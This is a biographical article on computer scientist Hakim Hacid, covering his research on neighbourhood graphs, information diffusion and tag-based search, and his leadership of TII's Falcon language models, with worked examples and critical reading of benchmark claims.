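# Hakim Hacid: from database research to leading the Falcon language models

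## Doctoral training in Lyon and early database research

Hakim Hacid is a computer scientist who leads the AI and Digital Science Research Center (AIDRC) in Abu Dhabi, which builds the Falcon language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write text. AIDRC is part of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an applied research institute that the government of Abu Dhabi founded in 2020 and funds. Hacid joined TII in 2022, a year before it released the first Falcon models. In September 2024, TII named him the centre's chief researcher (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024), and he is also its executive director. He came to language models late in his career; his first paper, from 2005, is about searching databases and belongs to a line of work on finding similar images.

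### Degrees and laboratory

Hacid has two master's degrees in computer science from the University of Lyon, one research and one professional, according to his Technology Innovation Institute staff profile, *Dr. Hakim Hacid*. His doctorate, also from Lyon, is in databases and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in large collections of data.

The best record of Hacid's doctorate is the 2002–2005 activity report (*Bilan*) of ERIC, a data-mining laboratory at Université Lumière Lyon 2. It lists him among some twenty thesis students, starting in 2004 with a grant from the Rhône-Alpes region and Djamel Abdelkader Zighed as his supervisor. The grant came through SIRIUS, a project to build an information retrieval system for health care and test it with users at the Léon Bérard cancer centre in Lyon. The region provided €1,500 a month for three years for Hacid's thesis and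 €3,000 for running costs. Neither the report nor TII's two accounts of his career give the thesis title or the year he defended it. The length of the grant suggests he defended it around 2007, but this is a guess.

Zighed was also his main co-author. He co-wrote 13 of the 19 papers dated up to the end of 2008 on the *Hakim Hacid* page of dblp, an online computer science bibliography. Searches for these papers may also turn up work by Mohand-Saïd Hacid, a different researcher with a much longer list of publications. He is a professor at the neighbouring Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1 and belongs to the database team at the LIRIS laboratory there, according to LIRIS's *Mohand-Said Hacid* page.

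### Finding similar images

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 mammograms and a doctor wants those most like a new one. The crude way is to compare the new image with all 10,000 and repeat this for the next patient. Working out in advance how every image relates to every other means comparing 49,995,000 pairs. The hospital needs an index, a structure built once that lets each search touch only a small part of the collection.

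Zighed's group had a method for searching image databases before Hacid arrived. *Topological Query in Image Databases* (Scuturici, Clech and Zighed, 2003) describes a program that extracts low-level features, a category that includes colour and texture, from each image and records them as a list of numbers. A list of *p* numbers is a point in a space of *p* dimensions, and similar images become points that lie close together. The researchers joined these points into a neighbourhood graph, which links two items when no other item lies between them by a stated distance rule. Given an example image, the program adds it to the graph and returns its neighbours. A user can also browse by following the links from image to image.

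The laboratory used one such graph in particular for its mammograms, the relative neighbourhood graph. Its rule is short. Two points share a link unless some third point is closer to both of them than they are to each other. In symbols, with *d* for distance, *p* and *q* share a link when

*d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ max{*d*(*p*, *r*), *d*(*q*, *r*)} for every other point *r*.

The formula can be pictured as two spheres, one centered on *p* and passing through *q*, the other centered on *q* and passing through *p*. Their lens-shaped overlap is called the "lune", and *p* and *q* are linked only if the lune is empty.

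Take four points in a plane: A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (1, 0.5) and D at (5, 0).

| Pair | Distance | Third point closer to both | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | C | no |
| A–C | 1.12 | none | yes |
| B–C | 1.12 | none | yes |
| A–D | 5 | B and C | no |
| B–D | 3 | none | yes |
| C–D | 4.03 | B | no |

The graph is a chain, A–C–B–D. A and B are fairly close but not linked, because C lies between them. B and D are further apart but linked, because nothing lies between them.

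This makes the graph different from the more common method of *k* nearest neighbours, which returns a fixed number of the closest points regardless of how the points are arranged. With *k* set to 2, D would get B and C as neighbours. In the graph it gets only B, because C lies behind B. ERIC called this kind of neighbourhood more natural because it depends on whether other points are nearby and not on distance alone. That is a judgement, and whether it gives doctors better matches would need to be tested. The graph is also always connected, so a user can move from any image to any other.

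### Adding a point without rebuilding the graph

These graphs take a lot of computation to build. The direct method checks every pair of points against each of the remaining points, so the work grows with the cube of the number of images. A thousand images need up to about 500 million checks. A working database also keeps growing, and the method would be impractical if each new mammogram required a complete rebuild.

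Adding a fifth point, E, to the four shows why a rebuild is wasteful. E is at (3.5, 0), halfway between B and D. It is 1.5 from each of them, and they are 3 apart, so E breaks the link B–D. The links B–E and E–D replace it. The other links, A–C and C–B, stay as they were, and E gets no link to A or C because B is in the way.

Starting again with five points would take at most 30 checks, since there are ten pairs and three possible third points for each. Most of these checks repeat old work. A pair that had no link before cannot gain one when a point is added, because the point that blocked the link is still there. That leaves the three old links, which need one check each against E, and the four possible links from E, which need at most three checks each, for a total of at most 15. The saving grows quickly with the number of points. Adding the thousand-and-first image takes about 500 million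 checks with a rebuild and about one million with an update.

Even a million steps is a lot for adding one image, and nearly all of them involve points far from the new one. *An Effective Method for Locally Neighborhood Graphs Updating*, Hacid's first paper, written with Zighed for the database conference DEXA in 2005, treats the update as a problem of point location, or finding where a new point falls in the space. On a line, a program can do this easily by repeatedly halving the range. In a plane, it can use a Voronoi diagram, which divides the surface into cells, one for each data point, so that every place belongs to its nearest point. Such diagrams become too complex to handle with more dimensions, and image features have many. The paper contributes a way to locate the point in such a space and then repair the graph only around it. Scuturici and her co-authors had already used a local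 update two years earlier, and Hacid and Zighed aimed to make updating faster.

Hacid developed the method further with Tetsuya Yoshida in two conference papers in 2007 and a journal article, *Neighborhood graphs for indexing and retrieving multi-dimensional data* (2010). He did most of this work as a doctoral student. Fergani and Soukhal, of the University of Tours, explain how the method works in *Algorithme incrémental pour les graphes de voisins relatifs* (2015). The program lists every point within a certain distance of the new point, which is set by a parameter. It deletes all links between listed points, then recalculates the links among them using the rule above.

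If the list in the example includes everything within 2 units of E, it contains B and D but not A or C. The program deletes B–D and tests the three pairs that B, D and E can form. B–D fails, B–E and E–D pass, and the graph is correct after three checks. For the database of a thousand images, a list of 50 neighbours would require about 62,000 checks instead of a million, plus the work of drawing up the list.

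The 2010 article adds deletion to the earlier method, along with a way to build the whole graph from nothing by inserting points one at a time with the local method. When E is deleted, the link B–D has to be restored, so the program must recheck pairs that had lost their link as well as the existing links. Hacid and Yoshida tested the approach in several experiments and concluded that it was effective. They were also concerned with the time it takes to fetch data, which a count of checks does not include. A large image collection does not fit in a computer's working memory, and reading from a disk is slow. One of their 2007 papers is about building the graph with reduced data access, and a French paper from 2010 is about reducing disk access.

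Five years later, Fergani and Soukhal described the method as the best approach they knew of, but noted that it is a heuristic, which usually gives a good answer but does not guarantee the right one. If the list in the example held B but not D, the link B–D would wrongly survive and E–D would never form. The only sure way to prevent such errors is to put every point on the list, but then each insertion takes as much work as a full rebuild. Building a graph of *n* points that way takes work in proportion to *n*⁴, compared with *n*³ for the direct method. A distance parameter that is too small therefore gives wrong links, while one that is too large loses the time the method was supposed to save.

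Their own alternative avoids the choice. It removes an old link exactly when the new point is closer to both ends than the ends are to each other. Then it sorts the other points by their distance from the new point and, for each possible new link, checks only the points that are nearer. For the five points above, this can give the exact answer in as few as five checks, three for the old links and two for the new ones. For a whole graph, the work stays within *n*³. In preliminary tests on random data of the same sizes that Hacid and Yoshida had used, it took about a quarter of the computing time of known methods. A local version for very large graphs gave better results than the 2010 method in less time. The exact ratio deserves little weight because these are first results in a two-page conference paper, but the argument for why the newer method does less work is sound. Hacid and Yoshida's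 method was useful, and others improved on it within a few years.

### From images to labels and texts

People search for images by what they show, but the computer has only numbers for each picture. Someone has to attach words, and the web has too many images to do this by hand. *Annotation semi-automatique de grandes BD images* (Hacid, 2006) proposes labelling images semi-automatically with a neighbourhood graph, which links similar images. The method places a new image in the graph and combines the labels of its neighbours, as the Lyon laboratory did to classify mammograms. Hacid called the work preliminary, and a longer English paper followed in 2007. The method can only pass on labels that a neighbour already has. It also assumes that images with similar features show similar things, which may not be true of a red car and a red apple.

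Much of the rest of his work from these years is about text. Nine of the 13 papers with Zighed on dblp have a third author, Ahmad El Sayed, who began a thesis under Zighed in the same year as Hacid. Several of them are about semantic distance, a number for how far apart two concepts are in meaning. The three computed it from a collection of texts and a taxonomy (a tree of concepts running from general to specific), so that the distance could change with the context. Others deal with clustering, which sorts documents into groups that nobody has defined beforehand. A program that keeps merging similar documents will eventually put them all in one group, so these papers are about how to find the best point to stop. One paper from 2007 combines text and images in one search system. All of this work involves measuring similarity, whether between pictures, words or documents.

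### New South Wales and data from the web

After Lyon, Hacid worked at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, which TII's accounts of his career omit. His co-authors there included Boualem Benatallah and Hye-Young Paik, and his research shifted from searching one large database to combining many sources. A 2008 paper from this transition, written with Benatallah and Athena Vakali and her collaborators, uses co-clustering, which groups two kinds of item at the same time, to find connections between sources of data that vary over time.

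The better-known work is *Data integration in mashups*, which Giusy Di Lorenzo, Hacid, Paik and Benatallah published in 2009 in SIGMOD Record, a journal for database researchers. A mashup is a small web application built from existing services. The standard example puts flat listings from one site on a map from another. Combining the data is difficult because one service may give a street address where the other expects coordinates, two listing sites may use different names for the rent, and the results go out of date unless they are fetched again. Database researchers had worked on such mismatches for years under the name of data integration, but mostly for organisations with specialists to do the job. Mashup tools such as Yahoo Pipes were meant to let people with little or no programming experience do it themselves. The article examines the strengths and weaknesses of these tools for data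 integration. Unlike the papers on neighbourhood graphs, it compares existing software rather than presenting a new algorithm.

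## Bell Labs and Zayed University: social networks, search and teaching

Hacid moved from Sydney to the French branch of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecom equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent. He continued to work on mashups there, now using people's social networks to suggest which services they might combine. But his research shifted mostly to how messages travel through social networks and how a search engine can learn from what users do on them.

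### Dates and posts

According to the 2024 announcement from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Hacid spent six years at Bell Labs, then worked at Zayed University in the United Arab Emirates as an associate professor and department chair before joining TII in 2022. His staff profile starts with Zayed University and omits Bell Labs. Another TII profile lists him as a former head of a research department at Bell Labs and of customer analytics at the telecom company Zain, without dates for either post.

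Hacid was probably at Bell Labs by October 2009, the date of the French application from which the family of one of his Alcatel-Lucent patents descends, according to the European Patent Office's *Management of Tags Related to Shared Multimedia Objects in a Telecommunication Network* (2019). He still gave Bell Labs France as his address in March 2013, in Guille, Hacid and Favre's *Predicting the Temporal Dynamics of Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2013). That summer, in Bouadjenek, Hacid and Bouzeghoub's *SoPRa* (2013), a paper for the search conference SIGIR, his address was Sidetrade, a company just outside Paris, with a note that the work was mainly from Bell Labs. TII's accounts do not mention Sidetrade, which sells software for managing customer relations and set up a data science lab in 2013, as Daily Research News (2019) reported. The timing fits his change of address, but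 the article does not connect him with the lab.

*PerSaDoR* (2016), by Bouadjenek, Hacid and colleagues, lists Hacid at Zayed University, so he had moved there by 2016. He may have been there by 2015, because the journal received the article in November of that year.

This evidence covers about three and a half years at Bell Labs, not six. An earlier start is hard to fit in after Lyon and Sydney. He may have returned after Sidetrade, since a manuscript by Bouadjenek, Hacid and Bouzeghoub (2015) lists an Alcatel-Lucent email address for him in August 2015. This is weak evidence, because authors often leave an old address on a manuscript. The same gap, from 2013 to 2015, is the most likely time for the job at Zain. His publications do not confirm that job or the headship at Bell Labs, but this proves little because neither post had to lead to papers.

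### How a message spreads

Hacid's best-known work from these years is on information diffusion, the spread of a message from user to user through a social network. To decide how many people to contact at the start of a campaign, a company needs a model of who passes what to whom. An authority needs the same kind of model to slow down a false rumour.

Much of this research starts from the independent cascade model, which represents a network as directed links between users and gives each link a probability of passing on a message. The message spreads in steps. A user who has just received it gets one chance to pass it to each contact who does not have it yet. The cascade ends when a step reaches nobody new.

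Suppose A has a message. A passes it to B with probability 0.5 and to C with probability 0.2, and if B receives it, B passes it to C with probability 0.4. The direct route to C fails with probability 0.8. The route through B works with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it also fails with probability 0.8. C misses the message only if both routes fail, so C receives it with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, nearly double the 0.2 from the direct route alone.

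The model has two weaknesses in practice. Its user has to supply the probabilities, and its steps don't correspond to real time, even though a message posted at three in the morning may sit unread until breakfast. An existing extension gives every arrow its own delay, so events happen in continuous time. Guille and Hacid (2012) built on this extension in *A Predictive Model for the Temporal Dynamics of Information Diffusion*, mainly by learning the probabilities from how people behave and letting them change with the time of day.

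For each pair of users they computed 13 numbers, all between 0 and 1, from a month of past activity.

| Dimension | Feature | Values per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Tweets per hour, capped at 1 | 2 |
| Social | Share of tweets directed at particular users | 2 |
| Social | How often others mention the user | 2 |
| Social | Whether each user has mentioned the other | 2 |
| Social | Overlap between the people the two users mention | 1 |
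| Topic | Whether the user has tweeted about the topic before | 2 |
| Time | Share of the user's tweets sent at this time of day | 2 |

Most features have two values, one for the sender and one for the receiver. For the time feature, the researchers divided the day into six blocks of four hours. If someone sends 45 of 60 tweets between 8 pm and midnight, the value is 0.75 in that block and low in the others.

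A logistic regression then turns the 13 values, *v*₁ to *v*₁₃, into a probability that the message passes:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*w*₀ + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*v*₁₃))

The weights *w* come from past examples. The delay has a simpler formula, ten hours multiplied by one minus the receiver's activity, so a user who tweets 0.3 times an hour responds after seven hours, and one who tweets every hour responds at once.

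### Testing the model on Twitter

Guille and Hacid used data collected by other researchers, which included 467 million tweets by 20 million users from June to December 2009 and a map of 1.47 billion follower links. They took four smaller networks from it, with about 11,600 to 44,400 users each. They measured the features in the November data and followed six topics in the December data.

Twitter data shows who tweeted about a topic and when, but not where they heard of it. The researchers assumed that users heard of a topic from the account they followed that had mentioned it most recently. They used equal numbers of cases where the topic passed to a follower and cases where it did not, so guessing would be right half the time. The logistic regression was right in 85% of cases and a decision tree in 91%. The researchers still chose the regression, partly because a tree is more likely to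 fit the quirks of its training data. Guille and colleagues reported that the regression was right in 79% of cases with the social features alone, so topic and time helped, but less than the social features.

The aim of classifying pairs was to predict how many tweets a topic would produce each day. Test topics included Google's purchase of a startup and a rumour about the release of a new iPhone. The model reproduced the waves of attention fairly well, including when they peaked, but Guille and Hacid said it failed to predict the volume of tweets accurately. The extended paper found that the predictions were consistently too low. One reason is that in the model, people other than those who start a topic hear of it only through the network, whereas real users also read the news.

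The extended paper compares the model with a forecast that today's volume will equal yesterday's. On average, the model's error was 41% lower for volume and 24% lower for the daily rise and fall, where the reduction ranged from 3% to 39%.

These gains are hard to take as evidence that the model can forecast. The model needs the number of users who start a topic as an input, and the researchers tried several numbers and kept the one that best matched the real curve. For the Google story in one network, 11 starters gave a reasonable curve, but 14 gave a predicted volume that was far too high. Across 24 predictions, the best number varied from 5 to 20. Someone following a live rumour has no finished curve to compare with, so they would not know which number to choose. The tests do show that local behaviour can reproduce the shape of a cascade, which is what the researchers set out to examine.

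They also saw support for the "two-step" theory of the sociologists Katz and Lazarsfeld, in which news goes from the media to a few opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. The experiment is relevant only to the second step, because it does not examine how the first users got the news.

Hacid's most widely read paper on the subject is probably *Information Diffusion in Online Social Networks* (2013), a survey by Guille, Hacid and colleagues, including Hacid's thesis supervisor, Zighed. It appeared in SIGMOD Record, which had also published his article on mashups. The survey divides the field into three problems: detecting topics that are becoming popular, modelling how they spread, and finding the users who spread them most effectively. It separates models that explain a past cascade from those that predict a future one, and groups the predictive models by whether they use the network's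 links. Independent cascade models do, but models borrowed from the study of epidemics usually don't; they track what share of a population has received the message and assume that anyone can meet anyone. The journal's page for the survey lists 1,036 downloads, which shows interest but doesn't measure how many researchers cited it or used its scheme.

### Search that learns from tags

At Bell Labs, Hacid also worked on search with Mohamed Reda Bouadjenek and Mokrane Bouzeghoub. An ordinary search engine gives two people who type the same word the same results, even if they mean different things by it. The three wanted to use tags, the short labels that people attached to web pages on bookmarking sites such as Delicious. Tags show what readers think a page is about and what each reader cares about.

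Their ranking function, SoPRa, combines three measures of similarity. One compares the query with the text of the page, another compares the query with the page's tags, and the third compares the page's tags with the tags the searcher has used. Rare tags count for more than common ones. The score of a page is

γ × profile match + (1 − γ) × (½ × tag match + ½ × text match)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the searcher's own interests count.

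Take someone who often tags pages about astronomy and who searches for "mercury". The numbers below are invented, with γ set to 0.7.

| Page | Text match | Tag match | Profile match | Score without profile | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The metal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The planet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The page about the metal ranks first without the profile, but using the profile puts the page about the planet well ahead. An extended version also gives more weight to tags from people whose tagging resembles the searcher's.

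Bouadjenek and colleagues tested both versions on Delicious data with 9.7 million bookmarks, about 319,000 users and 1.3 million web pages. Asking thousands of people to judge search results would have been expensive, so they used the existing tags instead. They picked 2,000 random pairs of a user and a tag, treated the tag as that user's query, and counted a page as a correct result if the user had given it that tag. Before each search they deleted the user's bookmarks with that tag so that the program could not look up the answer. They repeated the test ten times with new pairs.

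SoPRa did better than all the ordinary and personalised methods in the comparison, whatever the value of γ. The basic version worked best with γ between 0.6 and 0.8, so the searcher's interests should count for more than the query's match with the page. The extended version did better still, and changing γ barely affected its results. All the scores were low, below about 0.07 on scales that run to 1, partly because the test counts a useful page as wrong if the user never tagged it.

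The deletion before each search is also incomplete, because it removes only the tag used as the query. If the same user had labelled a page both "astronomy" and "planets", a search for "astronomy" leaves "planets" in the user's profile and among the page's tags. The remaining tag helps raise the ranking of a page that the test counts as correct. This favours any method that uses profiles. The extended version may benefit most, because the searcher's own tagging matches the searcher's profile more closely than anyone else's does. SoPRa's lead over other personalised methods is therefore more convincing than its lead over ordinary search. The researchers were preparing a test with real users, which would be a better measure.

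They built SoPRa into LAICOS, an open-source search platform. They continued to collaborate after Bell Labs, and dblp lists a 2019 journal article by the three on expanding search queries with tags. Bouadjenek and Hacid were still publishing together in 2026.

### Patents and suspicious behaviour

The SoPRa paper argues that using tags should not violate privacy because they contain no sensitive information about users. That is doubtful, since the method works by building a profile of a person's interests. One of Hacid's own patents, Alcatel Lucent's *Management of tags relating to shared multimedia objects in a telecommunications network*, addresses the risk that tags do reveal sensitive information. It describes a server that analyses the meaning of a tag on, for example, a shared photo and prepares alternatives. When someone else opens the photo, the server checks how that person is related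 to the owner and chooses which version to show. A friend might see "Anna's birthday at the Blue Bar", while a colleague might see only "party".

TII credits Hacid with several industrial patents. Patent Leaderboard, a website that compiles US patent records, lists three, all for Alcatel-Lucent:

| US patent | Subject | Co-inventors | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,424,688 | Displaying a virtual world | Maaradji, Hebbar | August 2016 |
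| 9,776,090 | Processing images and adapting how avatars appear | Hebbar, Maaradji | October 2017 |
| 9,817,830 | Managing tags on shared media | Stan | November 2017 |

The US application *Method For Displaying A Virtual World* by Hacid, Hebbar and Maaradji (2013) confirms the inventors of the first. Its method checks whether an object that a user's avatar can see is linked to the user in the service's social network and, if so, changes how the object looks. The European Patent Office granted the tag patent in January 2019, more than nine years after the French application. Hacid was already at Zayed University when the first of the three US patents was granted.

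Another group of papers, from 2011 and 2012, is about detecting suspicious behaviour. Hacid and his co-authors worked on visual tools for analysing communication logs, including one called Vizpicious. The logs show who contacts whom, which reveals an implicit social network even when nobody has declared a friendship. In their diffusion paper, Guille and Hacid gave criminal investigation as a use for this kind of analysis, saying that the flow of information within a group may offer hints about a person's guilt or innocence. The tools would help an investigator decide where to look, but because a record of contact does not show what two people talked about, they could also draw attention to people who had done nothing wrong.

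### Zayed University

At Zayed University, Hacid was an associate professor in the College of Technological Innovation and chaired its Department of Computing and Applied Technologies. TII does not say when he became chair. He was already publishing less. The dblp database lists 17 entries for 2011 and 2012 together but only seven for 2014 to 2018, excluding the conference volumes he edited. At least one of the seven, the PerSaDoR article, reports work mostly done at Bell Labs. Teaching, running a department and working in industry could all explain the drop.

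His subjects also became more varied. *Selected Works of Hakim Hacid*, bepress's online list of his publications at the university, includes papers on auditing databases for forensic work, car insurance on a blockchain, how people use Snapchat, and choosing who should carry out a step in a business process.

His work on false identities is the clearest continuation of his earlier research. In 2012, while at Bell Labs, he co-wrote a short paper on detecting people who hold several identities in a social network. He returned to the problem with Sumaya Khoory, Noora Al Roken and Maryam Al Abdooli. Their 2019 paper presents Speculo, a tool for exploring and detecting multiple identities, and a paper for a 2020 conference adds SpeculoLab, a protocol and tool for experiments on identity deception.

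Experiments are useful here because, on a real network, researchers usually can't check whether two accounts a program has linked belong to the same person. If volunteers create the false accounts as part of an experiment, the researchers know who is behind each one and can count the program's mistakes. But volunteers may not deceive the way people with something to gain do.

Hacid also helped bring two international conferences to Dubai. He co-edited the proceedings of WISE 2018, on web information systems, and of ICSOC 2020, on service-oriented computing (building software from separate services that communicate over a network). He was also the first-named editor for ICSOC 2021, which took place online, and he edited the workshop volumes for both ICSOC years. His co-editors included Benatallah and Paik, with whom he had written about mashups in Sydney. He and Tetsuya Yoshida, his collaborator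 on neighbourhood graphs, co-edited a volume from a WISE 2018 workshop on data quality and trust.

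## Joining TII and leading Falcon, 2022 to 2026

Hacid moved from Zayed University to TII in 2022. His first research there was on edge machine learning, which means running or training models on phones, sensors and other devices close to the user instead of in a data centre. *A Comprehensive Review and a Taxonomy of Edge Machine Learning* (Li, Hacid and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than fifty techniques for doing this.

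Such devices have little memory and power and often a poor connection, and their owners may not want to send private data elsewhere. Li and colleagues drew up twelve requirements, including speed, privacy and offline use, and examined which of them each technique meets. An application rarely needs all twelve; a self-driving car, for example, needs fast answers more than it needs to save power. Some techniques make a finished model easier to run, by compressing it or splitting it between several machines. Others train a model on the devices themselves, as in federated learning, where each phone trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model.

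Li and colleagues also objected that the largest models need so much data and computing power that they are usually closed to the public and too big for a phone or a small company. Hacid has since argued for small Falcon models on much the same grounds. His two other co-authors, Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah, were at that time leading work on a very large one.

### Credit for the first Falcon

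When the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) announced Falcon in March 2023, Debbah was chief researcher of AIDRC. He ran the centre from 2021 to 2023, according to Khalifa University, where he is now a professor. Almazrouei led the language model project and directed the AI Cross-Center Unit, the AIDRC team that built Falcon. By the launch of the largest model, Falcon-180B, in September 2023, Almazrouei was the unit's executive director and acting chief researcher, according to Arab News' *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model*. Hacid held both titles by 13 May 2024, when CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Releases New AI Model Series* (2024) quoted him on Falcon 2. He therefore took over between September 2023 and May 2024, and TII made him chief researcher in September 2024.

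In the announcement of that promotion, Najwa Aaraj, the Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive, counted "the launch of Falcon" among Hacid's achievements. The scientific record does not support this for the first models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) does not name Hacid among its 14 authors or in its acknowledgements. Its appendix on contributions, which records even who collected the books and who checked the hardware, names Julien Launay, Almazrouei and Debbah as the leaders.

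He may have helped in ways nobody wrote down, since he joined TII in the year the team began building its software. But a person with a large part in the project would almost certainly appear somewhere in such a detailed list. Aaraj's phrase fits Falcon 2 much better, because Hacid was in charge when TII released it. The team had also changed by then, with only three of the first paper's 14 authors among the 17 on the Falcon 2 report.

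These are the main language models TII has released under him:

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 | attention |
| Falcon Mamba | 2024 | 7 | state-space |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1, 3, 7, 10 | attention |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 | hybrid |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 | hybrid |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | 3, 7, 34 | hybrid |
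| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 | hybrid |

### From 180 billion parameters to 11 billion

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. The first Falcon models had 7, 40 and 180 billion of them. At two bytes each, the largest model's parameters take up 360 GB, and Almazrouei and colleagues expected users to run the model on eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each, which few people have. Falcon 2 has 11 billion parameters, which take up about 22 GB, and its designers wanted it to fit on a single 24 GB GPU.

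More training can make up for a model's smaller size. TII trained Falcon-40B on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 25 per parameter, and Falcon 2 on 5.5 trillion, or 500 per parameter. By a common rule of thumb, the computation needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Falcon 2 therefore took about one and a half times as much computation as Falcon-40B, but only about a tenth as much as Falcon-180B. TII pays for training once, and the smaller model is cheaper for users every time they run it.

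*Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes training in four stages. The first used 4.5 trillion tokens in passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Two short stages raised the limit to 4,096 and then 8,192, and the final stage used half a trillion tokens of higher-quality text, code and mathematics. At least 15% of the data in the first three stages was web text in ten languages other than English, twice the share in the earlier models. TII also released a version that answers questions about images.

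Malartic and colleagues, with Hacid as last author, reported that Falcon 2 surpassed Falcon-40B. Its average score on a standard set of six tests was higher, but most of the gain came from one test of school mathematics, where the score rose from about 21% to 54%. Falcon-40B stayed slightly ahead on two of the other five tests, including one on school science.

Meta, Google and the French company Mistral had also released strong models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Malartic and colleagues presented their work as part of that trend. Hacid favoured smaller models because more people could run them. "Not everyone has access to high-end GPUs to run models," he said in Capacity's *Inside Falcon*. He also wanted models that could work inside robots, since a robot may do something wrong while it waits for an answer from a data centre.

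### Attention and the cost of memory

Falcon 2 and the first Falcon models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Transformers rely on a mechanism called attention. For every token, the network computes a key, which it uses for matching, and a value, which holds content. To predict the next token, it compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and blends their values, giving the best matches the most weight. This makes it good at retrieving an exact detail from many pages back, but it has to keep all the keys and values in memory, so its memory use grows with every token.

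Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, and 2-byte numbers. For each token it stores

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. At 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, that comes to about 13 GB. A model of 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB itself, so a long text nearly doubles the memory it needs.

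A state-space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size. At each token *t* it updates the summary *h* and computes an output *y* from it:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

Here *x* is the current input, *A* sets how much of the old summary remains and *B* sets how much of the new input enters. If *A* were always 0.9, a word's contribution would shrink to about half a percent of its original size after 50 more words. In Mamba, a state-space design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, these factors depend on the current token, so a name can stay in the summary while filler fades quickly. Still, a summary of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a text that keeps getting longer.

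In 2023, Almazrouei and colleagues had passed over state-space models because nobody had shown that they worked at large scale. A year later, TII trained one, a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters, on 5.8 trillion tokens. Hacid was again last author on the paper, *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024). Most of the training data came from Falcon 2, but the team left out languages other than English because they feared that learning them would make such a small model worse at English.

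Based on the dimensions Zuo and colleagues give, the summary holds about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 MB at two bytes each. The transformer in the example above needs more memory than that after 128 tokens. They also had Falcon Mamba generate 130,000 tokens from a single starting token on one GPU. Its speed and memory use stayed constant, while Mistral's 7-billion-parameter transformer slowed down and used steadily more memory.

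That test measured whether the model could keep writing, not the quality of the text. TII had trained it on passages of at most 8,192 tokens, and Zuo and colleagues said that long texts had not been a priority. When a user supplies a long document, the model's memory use stays fixed only if the software processes the text piece by piece. If the software processes the whole document at once, memory use grows with the document's length.

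### How good was Falcon Mamba?

Zuo and colleagues compared their model with others on two sets of tests from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and used to run a widely watched leaderboard for them.

| Model | First set, average | General knowledge (in first set) | Second, harder set, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 64.09 | 62.11 | 15.04 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 64.28 | 58.37 | 13.78 |
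| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 62.28 | 66.43 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 63.75 | 64.56 | 15.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.97 | 64.16 | 14.50 |

TII produced Falcon Mamba's results on the first set of tests, and Hugging Face produced all the others. In Hugging Face's results on the second set, Falcon Mamba scored higher than Llama and Mistral. This was a real achievement for a model without attention, because such models had previously done well only at small scale or on a few tests.

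However, the lead depends on a single test in the second set, on following instructions, where Falcon Mamba scored 33 and Llama 3.1 scored 13. On the other five tests, Falcon Mamba averages 11.4, behind Mistral at 12.6, Gemma at 13.0 and Llama at 14.0. TII had included some examples of instructions in the last stage of training, which may explain part of the advantage. Zuo and colleagues reasonably called the model competitive, but the stronger claim that it outperforms transformers of its size depends on which tests are included in the average.

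Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. When TII released Falcon 2, it gave Gemma's average as 64.29, which was 0.01 points above Falcon 2's, according to CXO Insight Middle East. In the table by Zuo and colleagues, Gemma is half a point below Falcon 2.

They also acknowledged that state-space models may be worse than transformers at learning from examples in the prompt, and that better data may not close the gap. They thought a combination of the two designs might have the strengths of both.

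### Falcon 3 and an outside view

For Falcon 3, TII returned to attention and increased the training data to 14 trillion tokens. Hacid told Capacity that data quality mattered more than quantity, and that longer training after the main stage also improved the results. Some laptops can run the models without an internet connection. Capacity reported that Falcon 3 beat models of similar size from Meta, Google and Alibaba on standard tests.

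In 2025, Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*, citing Bloomberg, reported that no Falcon model was in the top 500 on Hugging Face's leaderboard and that Falcon had far fewer users than Meta's models. The leaderboard mixed models of all sizes, so a model with 10 billion parameters could rank low and still be good for its size. But TII had advertised its first place there in 2023, and other developers of open models had overtaken it by 2025.

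### The hybrid models

TII then built the combination that Zuo and colleagues had suggested. Each block of Falcon-H1 contains an attention part and a Mamba part, which process the same input in parallel. The network then joins their outputs. The attention part can retrieve exact details, while the Mamba part keeps a running summary with little computation.

The hybrid reduces the memory problem but doesn't remove it, because the attention part still stores keys and values for every token. With two key-value heads instead of eight, the example model above would store 3.3 GB at 100,000 tokens instead of 13 GB, but the amount would still grow with each token. Zuo and colleagues had given this growth as a reason for leaving attention out.

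Falcon-H1 came in six versions, the smallest with 500 million parameters. Hacid said in Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* that the smallest ones would bring powerful AI to edge devices, where privacy and fast responses are critical. Both are among the requirements in his 2023 review.

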